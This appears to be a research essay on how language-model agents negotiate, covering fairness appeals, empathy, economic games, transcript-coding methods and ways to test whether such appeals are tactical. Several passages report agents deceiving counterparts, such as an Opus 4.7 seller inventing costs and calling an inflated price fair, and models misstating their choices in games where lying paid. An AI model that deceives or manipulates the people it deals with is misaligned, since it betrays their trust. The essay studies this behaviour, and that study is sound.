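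Agents don't necessarily benefit from knowing what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations in each case. The agents' private reasoning shows that they understood the lists. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about what the seller wanted more than 70 percent of the time.

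Scores run from 0, the point at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is statistically reliable, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything they valued in return.

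Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed pairs the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much price mattered to each.

The informed sellers had the knowledge that perspective-taking provides, but they bargained more like the recruiters in Galinsky's experiment who empathized with the candidate. This kind of understanding helps the buyer but does little to help the seller exploit him.

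### Ultimatum games and memorised answers

Language models play the ultimatum game much as people do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites several studies in which models rejected low offers unless their prompts told them to act as purely rational maximisers. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles drawn from the World Values Survey offered an average of 41 out of 100, within the usual human range.

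This is weak evidence of what motivates a model, because models' training text contains many descriptions of the game. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's private reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. GPT-4 had learned the theoretically rational moves in the standard version, but when the researchers added a third turn, giving the first player the final decision, it was less likely to accept smaller shares, as people are. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more offers under induced sadness or disgust, as people did in experiments. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from accounts of those experiments.

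In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse, which removes one selfish reason for being generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 100 units to divide in this game. It gave away 46.4 percent on average, while people give about 28 percent. Its generosity wasn't very firm, since it gave 22.1 percent when a word in the prompt described the decision-maker as selfish.

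Zhang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity under generous and selfish prompts and combined the differences into a single adjustment. This moved the model towards equal splits or towards giving nothing, depending on the direction in which it was applied. The same adjustment also changed the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept, but hardly affected its answers to unrelated puzzles with numerical answers. This suggests that the model's ultimatum offers come at least partly from a general tendency to share, though it may also predict what the responder will accept.

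### Fair words when one side can't see the stakes

An ultimatum game with hidden stakes would be a better test, but there seems to be no published version with language models.

The closest experiment is probably the bargaining game in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). A buyer and a seller negotiated over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid was at least as high as the ask. Sometimes only one of them knew the other's limit. Both agents in a game ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each agent's prompt briefly described its character and situation but contained no instruction to appeal to fairness.

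Knowing the other side's limit didn't help agents get a larger share of the surplus. When only the seller knew the other's limit, it got between 28 and 42 percent, depending on the model. When both knew, the seller got between 43 and 50 percent. Informed buyers also got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the informed agents conceded towards the ambitious opening prices of agents that knew less. By contrast, human buyers in the experiment by Huang and colleagues benefited when sellers knew less.

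The informed agents still tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant an outright lie and 1 meant a misleading claim that wasn't technically a lie. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. One Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose limit was $1.29, offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

An Opus 4.7 seller used fairness more elaborately in a bread sale where neither side knew the other's limit. The seller could accept as little as $1.32 for the loaf, and the buyer could pay up to $2.64. The seller claimed $1.50 barely covered the flour and time, and later insisted it couldn't go below $2.30, which it called "a fair bakery premium". The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus.

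The seller's private notes for these rounds plan its prices in detail. Before the final offer, the seller writes that $2.30 will signal that the two sides are close to a deal. The notes don't mention fairness or the false claim about costs, so they don't show that the seller planned its use of the word "fair". The model may have considered more than it wrote down, because the prompt asked for only one to three sentences of strategy.

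Another comparison suggests that the word "fair" can be little more than a stock expression. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. In a sale of salt before this training, the seller offers "a fair price" of $5.50. After training, the wording is still friendly, with a mention of a fair price that benefits both parties, but the seller asks for $7.00, more than the buyer's limit of $6.17. This is only one pair of examples, although they report the same general pattern of bland language and more aggressive prices.

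### When a false message can pay

Experiments on deception provide better evidence that incentives can change what models write. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in games where each player chooses A or B. In the main game, the model chose first and then sent a message to the other player, who chose last. The players' interests were opposed, so a model that had chosen A could gain by writing that it had chosen B, though the prompt didn't suggest lying.

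The researchers ran each version of the game 144 times per model. In one control version, every outcome was worth zero points. In a second, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect that choice. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their own choice more often in the main game than in either of these controls.

The evidence for an effect of the points is weaker than that count suggests. Only four models misstated their choice more in the main game than in a cooperative game, and the effect of the points remained significant in the same four after a correction for multiple comparisons. Eight models became more truthful when the prompt reminded them that lying is morally wrong.

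Taylor and Bergen don't conclude that the models intended to deceive. They compare the behaviour to an anglerfish waving its lure, which attracts prey whether or not the fish understands why. Still, the models misstated their choices less often when the message arrived too late, which would not be expected if the misstatements were purely random.

It is unclear how far this applies to claims about fairness. "$70 is only fair" may be defensible whatever the speaker's motive, unlike "I chose B", which is either true or false. A model might have learned to avoid pointless lies but still call prices fair out of habit, since the phrase is easy to say and rarely gets anyone into trouble.

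### Imitation, politeness and calculation

Models show much of this behaviour because they imitate human writing. People often suggest splitting things down the middle and call it fair, so a model that has learned from their conversations will probably do the same. But Llama gave away far more in the dictator game than people do, and the agents selling houses asked far fewer empathetic questions than people do. Models may imitate what people write about sharing more closely than how people act when their own money is at stake.

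Training models to be polite, agreeable assistants could explain some of these differences, since it might lead them to share generously, build rapport and go along with a buyer's wishes. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless attitudes to agents in 2,700 ultimatum games with up to five rounds. The greedy agents almost always picked strategies that matched their attitude, but their results fell short of what the researchers expected from greedy people. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences moderates such extremes. This explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments compared the same model before and after that training.

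There is stronger evidence that agents calculate when they set prices and make factual claims than when they appeal to fairness. The bread seller planned its offers in advance, and many models misstated their choices more often when doing so could benefit them. A model can also calculate a price and, in the same message, call it "fair" out of habit, because sellers usually say something like that.

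Newer models may behave differently. Yao and colleagues tested three models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025. Two of the three were small and inexpensive. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* were even smaller, and many of Taylor and Bergen's were older. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used some of the strongest models available in spring 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable ones.

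More capable models may use these tactics more deliberately. Taylor and Bergen found that versions of Qwen and Mistral models trained for reasoning misstated their choices more often than the ordinary versions, and that their misstatements depended more on whether doing so could benefit them. Among the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared, Opus 4.7 received the lowest honesty ratings but earned almost the same average profit as the others. Because each model bargained with a copy of itself, anything one copy gained by misleading the other was the other's loss, so the similar averages don't show that dishonesty is useless.

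## Labelling fairness appeals and empathy displays in transcripts

Yao and colleagues reported that agents appealed to fairness in 17.4 percent of 2,880 rounds. A different definition of an appeal would have given a different percentage for the same conversations. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know how the researchers labelled the transcripts and how often two people would give the same message the same label.

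### Units and codebooks

A researcher first decides how much text each label should cover. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (Friedman, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compares three units. A speaking turn is everything one person says before the other replies. Turns are easy to identify, but a single turn may contain a greeting, a complaint and an offer. Sentences are smaller, but in a recorded conversation their boundaries depend on where the transcriber puts the full stops. A thought unit expresses a single idea, which makes it easier to label than a turn, but people take almost as long to divide a transcript into thought units as to label it.

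The choice of unit affects how frequent fairness appeals appear to be. Suppose the bicycle's seller writes only "I know money is tight, but $70 is only fair." All of her units contain a fairness appeal if the unit is the turn, but only half do if it is the thought unit. Yao and colleagues labelled whole rounds, which could contain up to ten messages. They counted a round once however often the agents mentioned fairness, so the share of messages with a fairness appeal is probably well below the 17.4 percent they found for rounds.

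A codebook sets out the rules for labelling, with definitions, examples and often near misses. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, developed one to study how 60 language models respond when a user insists, begs or flatters. Parikh read 40 transcripts, noted 97 kinds of behaviour and grouped them into a draft codebook. Six language models applied the draft to every transcript, and Parikh revised the definitions that they had applied differently. The final version had 17 labels for the manner of a response, including one for empathy. Parikh froze it before calculating any results, because someone who keeps adjusting the rules may label the same sentence differently at different times.

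Some labels need information that isn't in the transcript. Friedman and colleagues started from a master list of 47 negotiation labels but dropped "lying" because a reader who sees only the conversation can't know what is true. If the bicycle's seller writes that another buyer is coming at six, the transcript shows her claim, but not whether the buyer exists.

### What counts as a fairness appeal

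The CaSiNo corpus (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is one of the best-known sets of labelled negotiations. It contains 1,030 written negotiations in which two people played neighbours at a campsite and divided packages of food, water and firewood. Three researchers labelled 396 of these dialogues (4,615 messages) using nine strategy labels, and a message could have several.

The fairness label, Vouch-Fairness, marks messages that call attention to fairness "for personal benefit". These include explicit complaints such as "This deal is not fair," approval of a fair deal, and implied complaints such as "That would leave me with no water." The researchers applied the label to 439 messages, or 9.5 percent.

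The definition includes personal benefit, so applying the label means assuming something about the speaker's motive. This makes the label a poor starting point for finding out whether fairness appeals are selfish. Chawla and colleagues list it among the selfish strategies and report that people who used it more tended to score fewer points and be less satisfied with the outcome. That doesn't show that the appeals backfired, since people who receive bad offers have more reason to complain.

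Yao and colleagues use a rule that leaves motive out. A round contains a fairness appeal only if all three of these conditions hold:

- An agent explicitly refers to fairness, equality, balance, a fair share, an equal split, compromise or equitable treatment.
- The agent uses this language to justify, propose, evaluate or finalise a plan.
- The appeal concerns the division of resources and isn't merely polite.

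The rule excludes an equal split that an agent proposes without any of this language. It also excludes general agreement such as "sounds fair", unless the phrase anchors or justifies a concrete choice. Only messages to the other agent count, so an agent that mentions fairness only in its private reasoning doesn't get the label.

Yao and colleagues also instruct the judge, a language model, not to assess whether an appeal is sincere or whether the proposed plan is good. They identify perfunctory fairness in a later step, by comparing the agents' words with their orders and scores. Separating the two steps is sensible because readers can usually agree on whether a message contains the word "fair" but may disagree widely about why an agent wrote it. Also, if the label required insincerity, a finding that fairness appeals are insincere would be true by definition.

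The rule is narrow, however. It misses "I put on the new tyres, so I should get what they add", which is an argument from equity but doesn't explicitly state any of the listed ideas. It often misses arguments from need and precedent for the same reason.

A broader label comes from research on disputes, which often sorts statements into interests, rights and power. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) applies the label Rights to any statement that refers to norms, rules or fairness, such as a seller's "According to the policy, I cannot give you a refund." A customer's reply that the policy is unjust would get the same label, so a count of Rights statements combines appeals to fairness with appeals to existing rules.

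### Labelling empathy, emotion and politeness

Empathy is harder to label than fairness because fewer words reliably signal it. In CaSiNo, the Empathy label covers positive acknowledgement of the other person's circumstances, as in "Oh I wouldn't want for you to freeze." The three researchers applied it to 254 messages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 for Empathy, compared with 0.62 for Vouch-Fairness and 0.89 for arguments about other people's needs. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Chawla and colleagues considered 0.42 too low and left Empathy out of their analysis. The figure is a rough estimate because they measured agreement on only ten dialogues, or about 120 messages, of which about seven would have contained empathy at the overall rate.

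Kwon and colleagues have no separate label for empathy. They place "I understand you want this refund because of your nephew" under Interests, along with other references to needs and concerns. "I'm sorry" usually goes into a residual category with "thank you" and "OK". An agent could therefore express much more sympathy without any single label measuring the change.

Other researchers label emotions instead of strategies. In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected disputes over a basketball jersey from 4,061 participants in more than 75 countries, who afterwards rated how much frustration they and the other side had expressed. Rakshit and colleagues used 2,025 of these disputes, with 21,681 messages, to compare two automatic labelling methods. The older method, a version of Google's T5 model trained on Twitter posts, chose one of six emotions for each message from that message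 alone. The newer method, GPT-4o, also used the earlier messages and divided a total weight of 1 among six emotions and "neutral".

T5 labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as anger. When a seller said they were sorry to hear about the wrong shirt, GPT-4o labelled the message as compassion. T5 had no label for compassion and labelled it as sadness. Across whole disputes, GPT-4o's anger scores had a correlation of 0.54 with reported frustration, compared with 0.29 for T5's.

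That supports GPT-4o's anger scores more than its compassion scores, because participants didn't report how much compassion either side had expressed. Dividing a fixed total among emotions is also a problem for mixed messages. If a seller writes "I understand, but your review is a lie", the anger in the second half lowers the compassion score below what "I understand" would get on its own.

The simplest methods count thanks, apologies, polite phrases or words with a positive tone, as researchers did for the warm and cold agents in the MIT competition. Counting is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can mislabel phrases because it ignores context. It could label "the frame is in fair condition" as a fairness appeal, or the sarcastic "thank you so much for wasting my afternoon" as polite.

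Word counts can also miss the strategy behind the words. Kwon and colleagues counted words associated with dispute strategies, including politeness and power, in disputes simulated by four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least humanlike use of these words but the most humanlike mix of strategies. Parikh had more success with a simple search for empathy phrases. Across the 60 models, how often the search found empathy correlated at 0.71 with how often the judges did. A phrase search may therefore be good enough to tell which models express more empathy, even if it gets many individual messages wrong.

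Chawla and colleagues measured how much a classifier gains by using more than isolated words. Their measure, F1, is high only when a classifier finds most of the real cases and most of the cases it reports are right. For Vouch-Fairness, a classifier that considered only which words occurred scored 0.50. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.62 when trained on that label alone and up to 0.68 when trained on seven strategies together.

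### Six messages about a bicycle

The invented negotiation below is labelled twice, once under the rule of Yao and colleagues and once under the CaSiNo codebook, to show how the rules differ in practice.

| Message | Fairness appeal (Yao and colleagues) | CaSiNo labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller: "It's $75. I've just put new tyres on, so I think that's a fair price." | Yes | Vouch-Fairness |
| 2. Buyer: "I need it to get to my new job, and $75 would leave me with nothing for the week." | No | Self-Need, perhaps Vouch-Fairness |
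| 3. Seller: "I understand how hard it is to start a job without a way to get there, so take it today for $70." | No | Empathy |
| 4. Buyer: "My neighbour sold the same model for $55. Would you take $60?" | No | None |
| 5. Seller: "Let's split the difference at $65. That's fair to both of us." | Yes | Vouch-Fairness, Coordination |
| 6. Buyer: "Sounds fair. I'll come by on Friday." | Unclear | Vouch-Fairness |

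Two or three of the six messages appeal to fairness under the first rule, and three or four do under the CaSiNo rule. Neither rule covers the argument from precedent in message 4. Message 2 is in doubt because "would leave me with nothing" closely resembles the CaSiNo example about water.

In message 3, the seller expresses empathy about the buyer's difficulty getting to work and, in the same sentence, uses that difficulty as a reason for him to pay $70 today. The Empathy label doesn't show this, because the message would have the same label if she had written "so I'll bring it round on Sunday". Splitting the sentence doesn't help either, because the first half becomes a statement about his interests and the second a proposal, losing the "so" that joins them. A researcher who wants to find such messages needs another label, such as one for an empathy phrase followed by a request in the same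 message.

"Sounds fair" is ambiguous for a different reason. Yao and colleagues exclude it as general agreement but include language that finalises a plan. Here the buyer is accepting $65 immediately after the seller has called it fair, so he may be endorsing her argument or may just mean "OK". A codebook can settle such cases with a rule, for example that "sounds fair" counts only if the speaker gives a reason. The choice of rule is partly arbitrary, but every coder has to apply the same one.

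### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units that two readers label the same way. This percentage is misleading when a label is rare. If only 2 percent of messages contain a threat, someone who labels every message "no threat" without reading it will agree with a careful reader on 98 percent of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p₀ is the share of units on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates, then

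κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Yao and colleagues compared human labels with those of their judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 40 rounds. Fairness appeals were present in 20 percent of the rounds according to the human labels and 27.5 percent according to the judge, with a kappa of 0.66. These figures imply that 7 rounds were labelled as containing fairness appeals by both, 4 by the judge alone, and 1 by humans alone.

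| | Judge: appeal | Judge: no appeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: appeal | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Human: no appeal | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

The two labellers agree on 35 of the 40 rounds, 7 with an appeal and 28 without, so p₀ is 0.875. By chance, both would find an appeal in 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.055 of the rounds and both would find none in 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.58, so pₑ is 0.635. Kappa is therefore 0.24 / 0.365, or 0.66. When the labels also had to identify which agent made the appeal, kappa was 0.55 for one agent and 0.63 for the other. For threats it was 0.79, but that figure depends on only two rounds in which the human labels included a threat.

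Kappa tends to be low for rare labels even when readers make few mistakes, so some researchers use other measures. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. On the 40 rounds above, AC1 would be 0.80. Labels can therefore appear much better in a paper that reports AC1 than in one that reports kappa, even when they are equally good.

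Li and colleagues studied messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Three experts labelled 128 messages, with an average agreement of 0.68 (AC1). Small language models matched the experts better than crowd workers did, especially when the prompt included both instructions and examples. The models identified apologies and compliments easily, but rapport was harder, and statements of personal thoughts and feelings were among the hardest. Warmth is probably closer to rapport than to apologies, so its labels call for more caution.

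High agreement can also come from giving annotators an easier task. Kwon and colleagues' annotators first tried to label disputes themselves and agreed poorly. They then judged whether GPT-4o's labels were correct, and their agreement was above 0.80 for every strategy. But two people who would have chosen different labels may both accept a model's label. For example, many readers would accept either Self-Need or Vouch-Fairness for "$75 would leave me with nothing for the week".

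Kwon and colleagues treated the approved labels as correct and tested GPT-4.1 against them. It scored 81 percent overall, with an F1 of 0.83 for Rights and 0.71 for Interests. These scores may be too high, since GPT-4.1 could match GPT-4o's labels just by being a similar model.

### Using language models as judges

A language model can label a conversation for a few cents, but one that labels clear examples well may still mislabel real conversations. Friedman and colleagues gave Claude 2 sample sentences written to illustrate 19 negotiation labels, and it classified 96 percent of the test sentences correctly. On four real transcripts, it matched the human labels only 30 percent of the time. Unlike the sample sentences, real conversations include people interrupting themselves, leaving sentences unfinished and referring to things they said earlier.

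The researchers then switched to a 13-label scheme and put five human-labelled transcripts into the prompt. With Claude 3 Opus, the match rose to 73 percent, although it fell to 65 percent on negotiations about other subjects. They also had the model label every transcript five times and kept only the labels it assigned at least three times.

Some of the remaining mismatches were human errors. New readers reviewed 100 of the mismatches without knowing which label came from the model, and they preferred the model's label 68 percent of the time. The model's consistency across five runs is weaker evidence that its labels are correct, since it can make the same mistake five times.

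More recent studies differ on whether models label more consistently than people. Parikh had three people and six models label the same 50 transcripts, and agreement was higher among the models (alpha 0.66) than among the people (0.46). In *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4.1 labelled bargaining strategies and three people checked a sample. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, and their average agreement with the model was 0.62. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that models generally agreed with each other less than people did, particularly on subjective labels. It therefore counted a label only when all three models assigned it, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

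The number of labels and how similar they are probably explain part of the difference. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three models labelled 10,600 messages from conversations about donating to charity, choosing from 41 strategies. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and all three chose the same strategy for only 34 percent of messages. An expert who reviewed 100 labels accepted 84. Most of the disputed labels involved neighbouring strategies, such as an emotional appeal and an empathy appeal. Deciding whether a round contains an explicit fairness appeal is easier than choosing among 41 overlapping strategies.

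Parikh's results suggest that people sometimes overlook empathy when labelling transcripts. At first, Parikh and one of the other readers agreed on the empathy label with a kappa of only 0.33. Parikh then reviewed the cases where the models' labels differed from the human ones and corrected the human labels. Agreement with the other reader, who hadn't seen the models' labels, rose to 0.83. Parikh may have passed over phrases such as "I completely understand" on a first reading because they are so common.

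The corrected labels depend partly on the models, though. Across all label types, Parikh added 113 labels that people had missed, and at least three models had already proposed 112 of them. An empathy display that both the people and the models overlooked would still be unlabelled.

### False alarms when a label is rare

A judge can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it reports a rare label. Suppose a judge finds 80 percent of the units that carry a label (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90 percent of the units that don't (its specificity). The table shows what it would do with 1,000 units if the label were as common as fairness appeals (17.4 percent) or as rare as threats (2.4 percent), using Yao and colleagues' figures.

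| | Label in 17.4% of units | Label in 2.4% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Units that carry the label | 174 | 24 |
| Correct alarms | 139 | 19 |
| False alarms | 83 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 63% | 16% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but far more units lack the rare label, and it wrongly flags a tenth of them. Kappa between the detector's labels and the true labels would fall from 0.63 to 0.24.

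This is an illustration, not an estimate for Yao and colleagues' judge. If that judge had wrongly reported threats in 10 percent of the rounds without them, it would have reported threats in at least about 10 percent of all rounds. It reported them in 2.4 percent, so its specificity for threats must be much higher than 90 percent.

The 17.4 percent is also the share of rounds in which the judge reported a fairness appeal, which may differ from the share that contained one. In the 40 rounds with human labels, the judge found seven of the eight appeals and raised four false alarms in the other 32 rounds. If it performed equally well on the whole collection, the true share x would satisfy

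0.875x + 0.125(1 − x) = 0.174,

which makes x about 6.5 percent. But if it had raised one false alarm instead of four, the same calculation would give 17 percent. Forty rounds are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

Errors of this kind also shrink real differences. Suppose one agent appeals to fairness in 30 percent of its messages and another does so in 10 percent. The detector in the table would flag 31 and 17 percent, reducing the measured gap from 20 percentage points to 14. Errors that affect one agent more than the other can also create a difference where none exists, for example if one model usually writes "fair", another writes "that works for both of us", and the judge labels only the first as a fairness appeal.

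When a label is rare, a researcher can read every case that the judge flags. Yao and colleagues' judge flagged threats in 68 rounds, which a person could check in an afternoon. This check would find the false alarms but not the threats that the judge missed, so the person should also read a random sample of the other rounds.

### Irony, culture and shared habits

A buyer who answers a price of $78 with "wow, how fair of you" is complaining. Yao and colleagues' rule counts this as a fairness appeal, which is reasonable because the buyer is criticising the price as unfair. But the label doesn't record whether a speaker is calling the terms fair or unfair, and a program that counts positive words would treat the complaint as praise. Jokes can also be mislabelled. In Anthropic's market, a literal reader would label the cowboy's joke about worn-out boots as an appeal to need.

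The same words can also mean different things in different places. Hale and colleagues used GPT-4o's emotion labels to predict how satisfied people were after a dispute. A formula fitted to disputes between Americans explained 24 percent of the variation in satisfaction in other American disputes, but only 14 percent in disputes between Mexicans and 5 percent in disputes between South Africans. GPT-4o may have misread emotions in the Mexican and South African messages, or the emotions may have affected satisfaction differently. Hale and colleagues had no emotion labels from people in those countries, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart. They also warn that the emotion categories are largely Western.

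This problem may especially affect empathy labels. A seller who asks about a buyer's family before discussing the price may just be showing good manners where people expect the question, but may seem unusually kind or obviously tactical where they don't.

Language models can also share habits with the agents they judge. A model that has learned to begin refusals with "I completely understand" may label the phrase as empathy, while a person who has read it many times would see it as padding. Parikh tested whether judges favoured their own company's models by removing each company's judges in turn, and the differences in empathy between companies' models remained. Yao and colleagues used Gemini for their fairness labels, and none of the agents in their study ran on a Google model.

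Neither precaution can reveal a habit that all the models share. They learned from much of the same text, and many had similar training in politeness. Parikh's phrase search is a partial check because it doesn't depend on a model's interpretation, but it can find only the phrases that someone thought to include. A person can read a sample without knowing which agent wrote each message or what the judge decided, but they too may by now be used to how language models write.

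## Testing whether a labelled move is instrumental

Even if a judge correctly labels every fairness appeal in several hundred bicycle sales, an agent that calls prices fair out of habit and one that does it to raise the price could produce the same labels. To tell them apart, researchers can study what comes before and after the appeals, whether the agent cites a different fairness norm when its interests change, and whether its offers match its words. They can also read its private reasoning, or rerun the conversation with something changed.

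Anyone who has the transcripts and knows both sides' limits can study the sequences, norms and offers. But a single appeal always has several possible explanations, so these tests compare rates across many negotiations. Reading the agent's private reasoning and rerunning conversations can reveal more from fewer cases, but both require access to the agent.

### What comes before and after an appeal

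An agent that uses fairness as a tool should appeal to it more after a poor offer than after a good one, and the other side should then concede more than it otherwise would. Sequence analysis can test both predictions. *Talking it through* (Adair and Loewenstein, 2013) describes its most common form, lag-sequential analysis, which measures how likely each response is after a given move. The paper also explains that order matters because an offer on a single issue looks like an attempt to claim value, but a series of such offers can lead two negotiators to a trade that suits both.

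The lag table below uses invented figures for 1,000 replies by a bicycle seller's agent. A poor offer is a bid that would give the seller less than a quarter of the surplus.

| Buyer's last offer | Seller's reply | Number of replies | Buyer then raises the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | With a fairness appeal | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| Poor | Without one | 280 | 140 (50%) |
| Better | With a fairness appeal | 60 | 20 (33%) |
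| Better | Without one | 540 | 168 (31%) |

The agent appeals to fairness in 30 percent of its replies to poor offers and 10 percent of its replies to better ones, as a tactical agent would. Buyers raise their bids after 51 percent of all appeals and 38 percent of other replies, a gap of 13 points. But part of the gap exists because buyers who bid low have more room to go up, whatever the seller writes. Among replies to poor offers, the gap is 10 points with a standard error of about 5, so it could be chance. The true uncertainty is larger because replies from the same sale resemble each other.

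Even a reliable gap could be caused by something that accompanies the appeals, such as firmness on price. This is the main source of false positives in sequence analysis, and collecting more transcripts doesn't remove it.

Buyers may also have made the same concession anyway. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* that people favour offers halfway between the two most recent ones, using data from seven settings that included used cars, insurance claims and auto rickshaw rides. A buyer who moves to the midpoint after hearing "let's be fair" may just be doing what bargainers usually do.

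Detecting a true difference of 10 points would take roughly 390 replies of each kind. Empathetic probing was rare among the models in *LLM Rationalis?*, and getting that many replies to a move this rare requires a very large collection. If a move appears in 5 percent of messages, collecting 390 examples would take about 7,800 messages.

A Markov model extends the lag table by estimating the probability of each move from the moves before it. This helps to detect repetition that could be mistaken for strategy. An agent that has called one price fair may call the next one fair because the phrase is already in the conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tests for such carryover in language models by comparing the probability of a behaviour after a turn that contained it with the probability after a turn that didn't. A difference indicates that the behaviour depends on the conversation's history.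 *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) predicted whether models would agree at each turn of a conversation. The average error was 12.2 percent assuming a constant rate of agreement and 7.1 percent when the prediction also used the previous turn. A researcher studying fairness appeals should therefore check that poor offers still predict appeals after accounting for whether the agent's previous message contained one.

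Researchers have used sequence analysis on human negotiations for decades. *The Negotiation Dance*, by Adair and Brett, followed sequences of information and influence in 236 negotiating pairs. *Foundations and Evidence for an Interaction-Based Approach to Conflict Negotiation* studied nine hostage negotiations and 20 divorce mediations, and found that chains of no more than four moves were needed to predict what negotiators would do next.

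The most relevant human study is on active listening, which Voss recommends as part of tactical empathy. *Active Listening in Integrative Negotiation* (Jäckel et al., 2025) analysed 17,120 thought units from 48 negotiations. Active listening followed multi-issue offers more often than chance would predict. After that combination, negotiators made more value-creating statements and fewer value-claiming ones. Pairs with more such combinations also earned more jointly, though neither the offers nor the listening alone predicted this. The researchers found no evidence that listening improved understanding or rapport, the usual explanations for why it works.

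There seems to be no published lag analysis of fairness appeals by language-model agents. Yao and colleagues related appeals to how a round ended, but not to the offer that came just before.

### Whether the norm follows the agent's interests

To test whether an agent invokes equality only when equality favours it, a researcher needs matched games that differ only in whom an equal split would benefit. Suppose two people have repaired and sold some bicycles together, and their agents are dividing the profit. An equal split favours whoever did less of the work, which is the agent's principal in half of the games and the other person in the rest.

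Say the agent invokes an equal split in 60 of 100 games where it pays and in 12 of 100 where it doesn't. The difference is 48 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) = 0.059,

or about 6 points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 36 to 60 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

That calculation treats the games as independent. If the researcher ran ten scenarios ten times each, and runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the difference would still be clear. If the judge were as error-prone as the detector in the labelling example, the measured difference would be about 34 points.

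The researcher should also look at what the agent says in the 88 games where it doesn't mention equality. If it argues there that people should be paid for their work, it is switching norms. If it says nothing about fairness, it may only be keeping quiet about a norm that would cost it money.

People do switch. In *Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2011), people earned money at different rates of pay, and then one of them divided the total. This setup can expose switching. Suppose the divider did six units of work and the other person did four.

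| Principle | Divider's share if paid $1 a unit and the other person $2 | Divider's share if paid $2 a unit and the other person $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the money equally | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| Divide it by work done | $8.40 | $9.60 |
| Let each keep what they earned | $6.00 | $12.00 |

A selfish divider would split money by work done when their own work was badly paid, and by earnings when it was well paid. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido found this general pattern. No single principle explained the divisions, and dividers chose whichever one paid them most.

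Switching norms doesn't establish that anyone is being cynical. In *Egocentric Norm Adoption*, Neuber (2021) removed the financial reason to switch. He put participants in pairs and arranged the pairs in a circle, so that each person helped decide how to divide points in the next pair but could never affect their own payoff. Equality conflicted with rewarding contributions in one task and with maximising the total in another. Participants still leaned towards the norm that would have benefited someone in their own role. Their guesses about what others would choose leaned the same way, which suggests that they didn't notice the bias. Those who reported taking other people's perspectives more often were less biased.

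Sincere bias is therefore the main false positive in a test of norm switching. A model could have learned a similar bias from text in which people argue their own side. The researcher can at least measure how far the agent departs from its neutral judgement by asking the same model to advise on the division without representing anyone. *Money or Morality* describes the same comparison in people, between bargainers' arguments and their views as impartial spectators.

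The matched games also have to use the same form of communication. In a three-person experiment by Neuhofer (2020), free-form chat made people give more weight to need, while exchanging only numbers led to more divisions based on entitlement. A researcher who compared an agent that chats with one that only sends offers could mistake the effect of the format for strategic switching.

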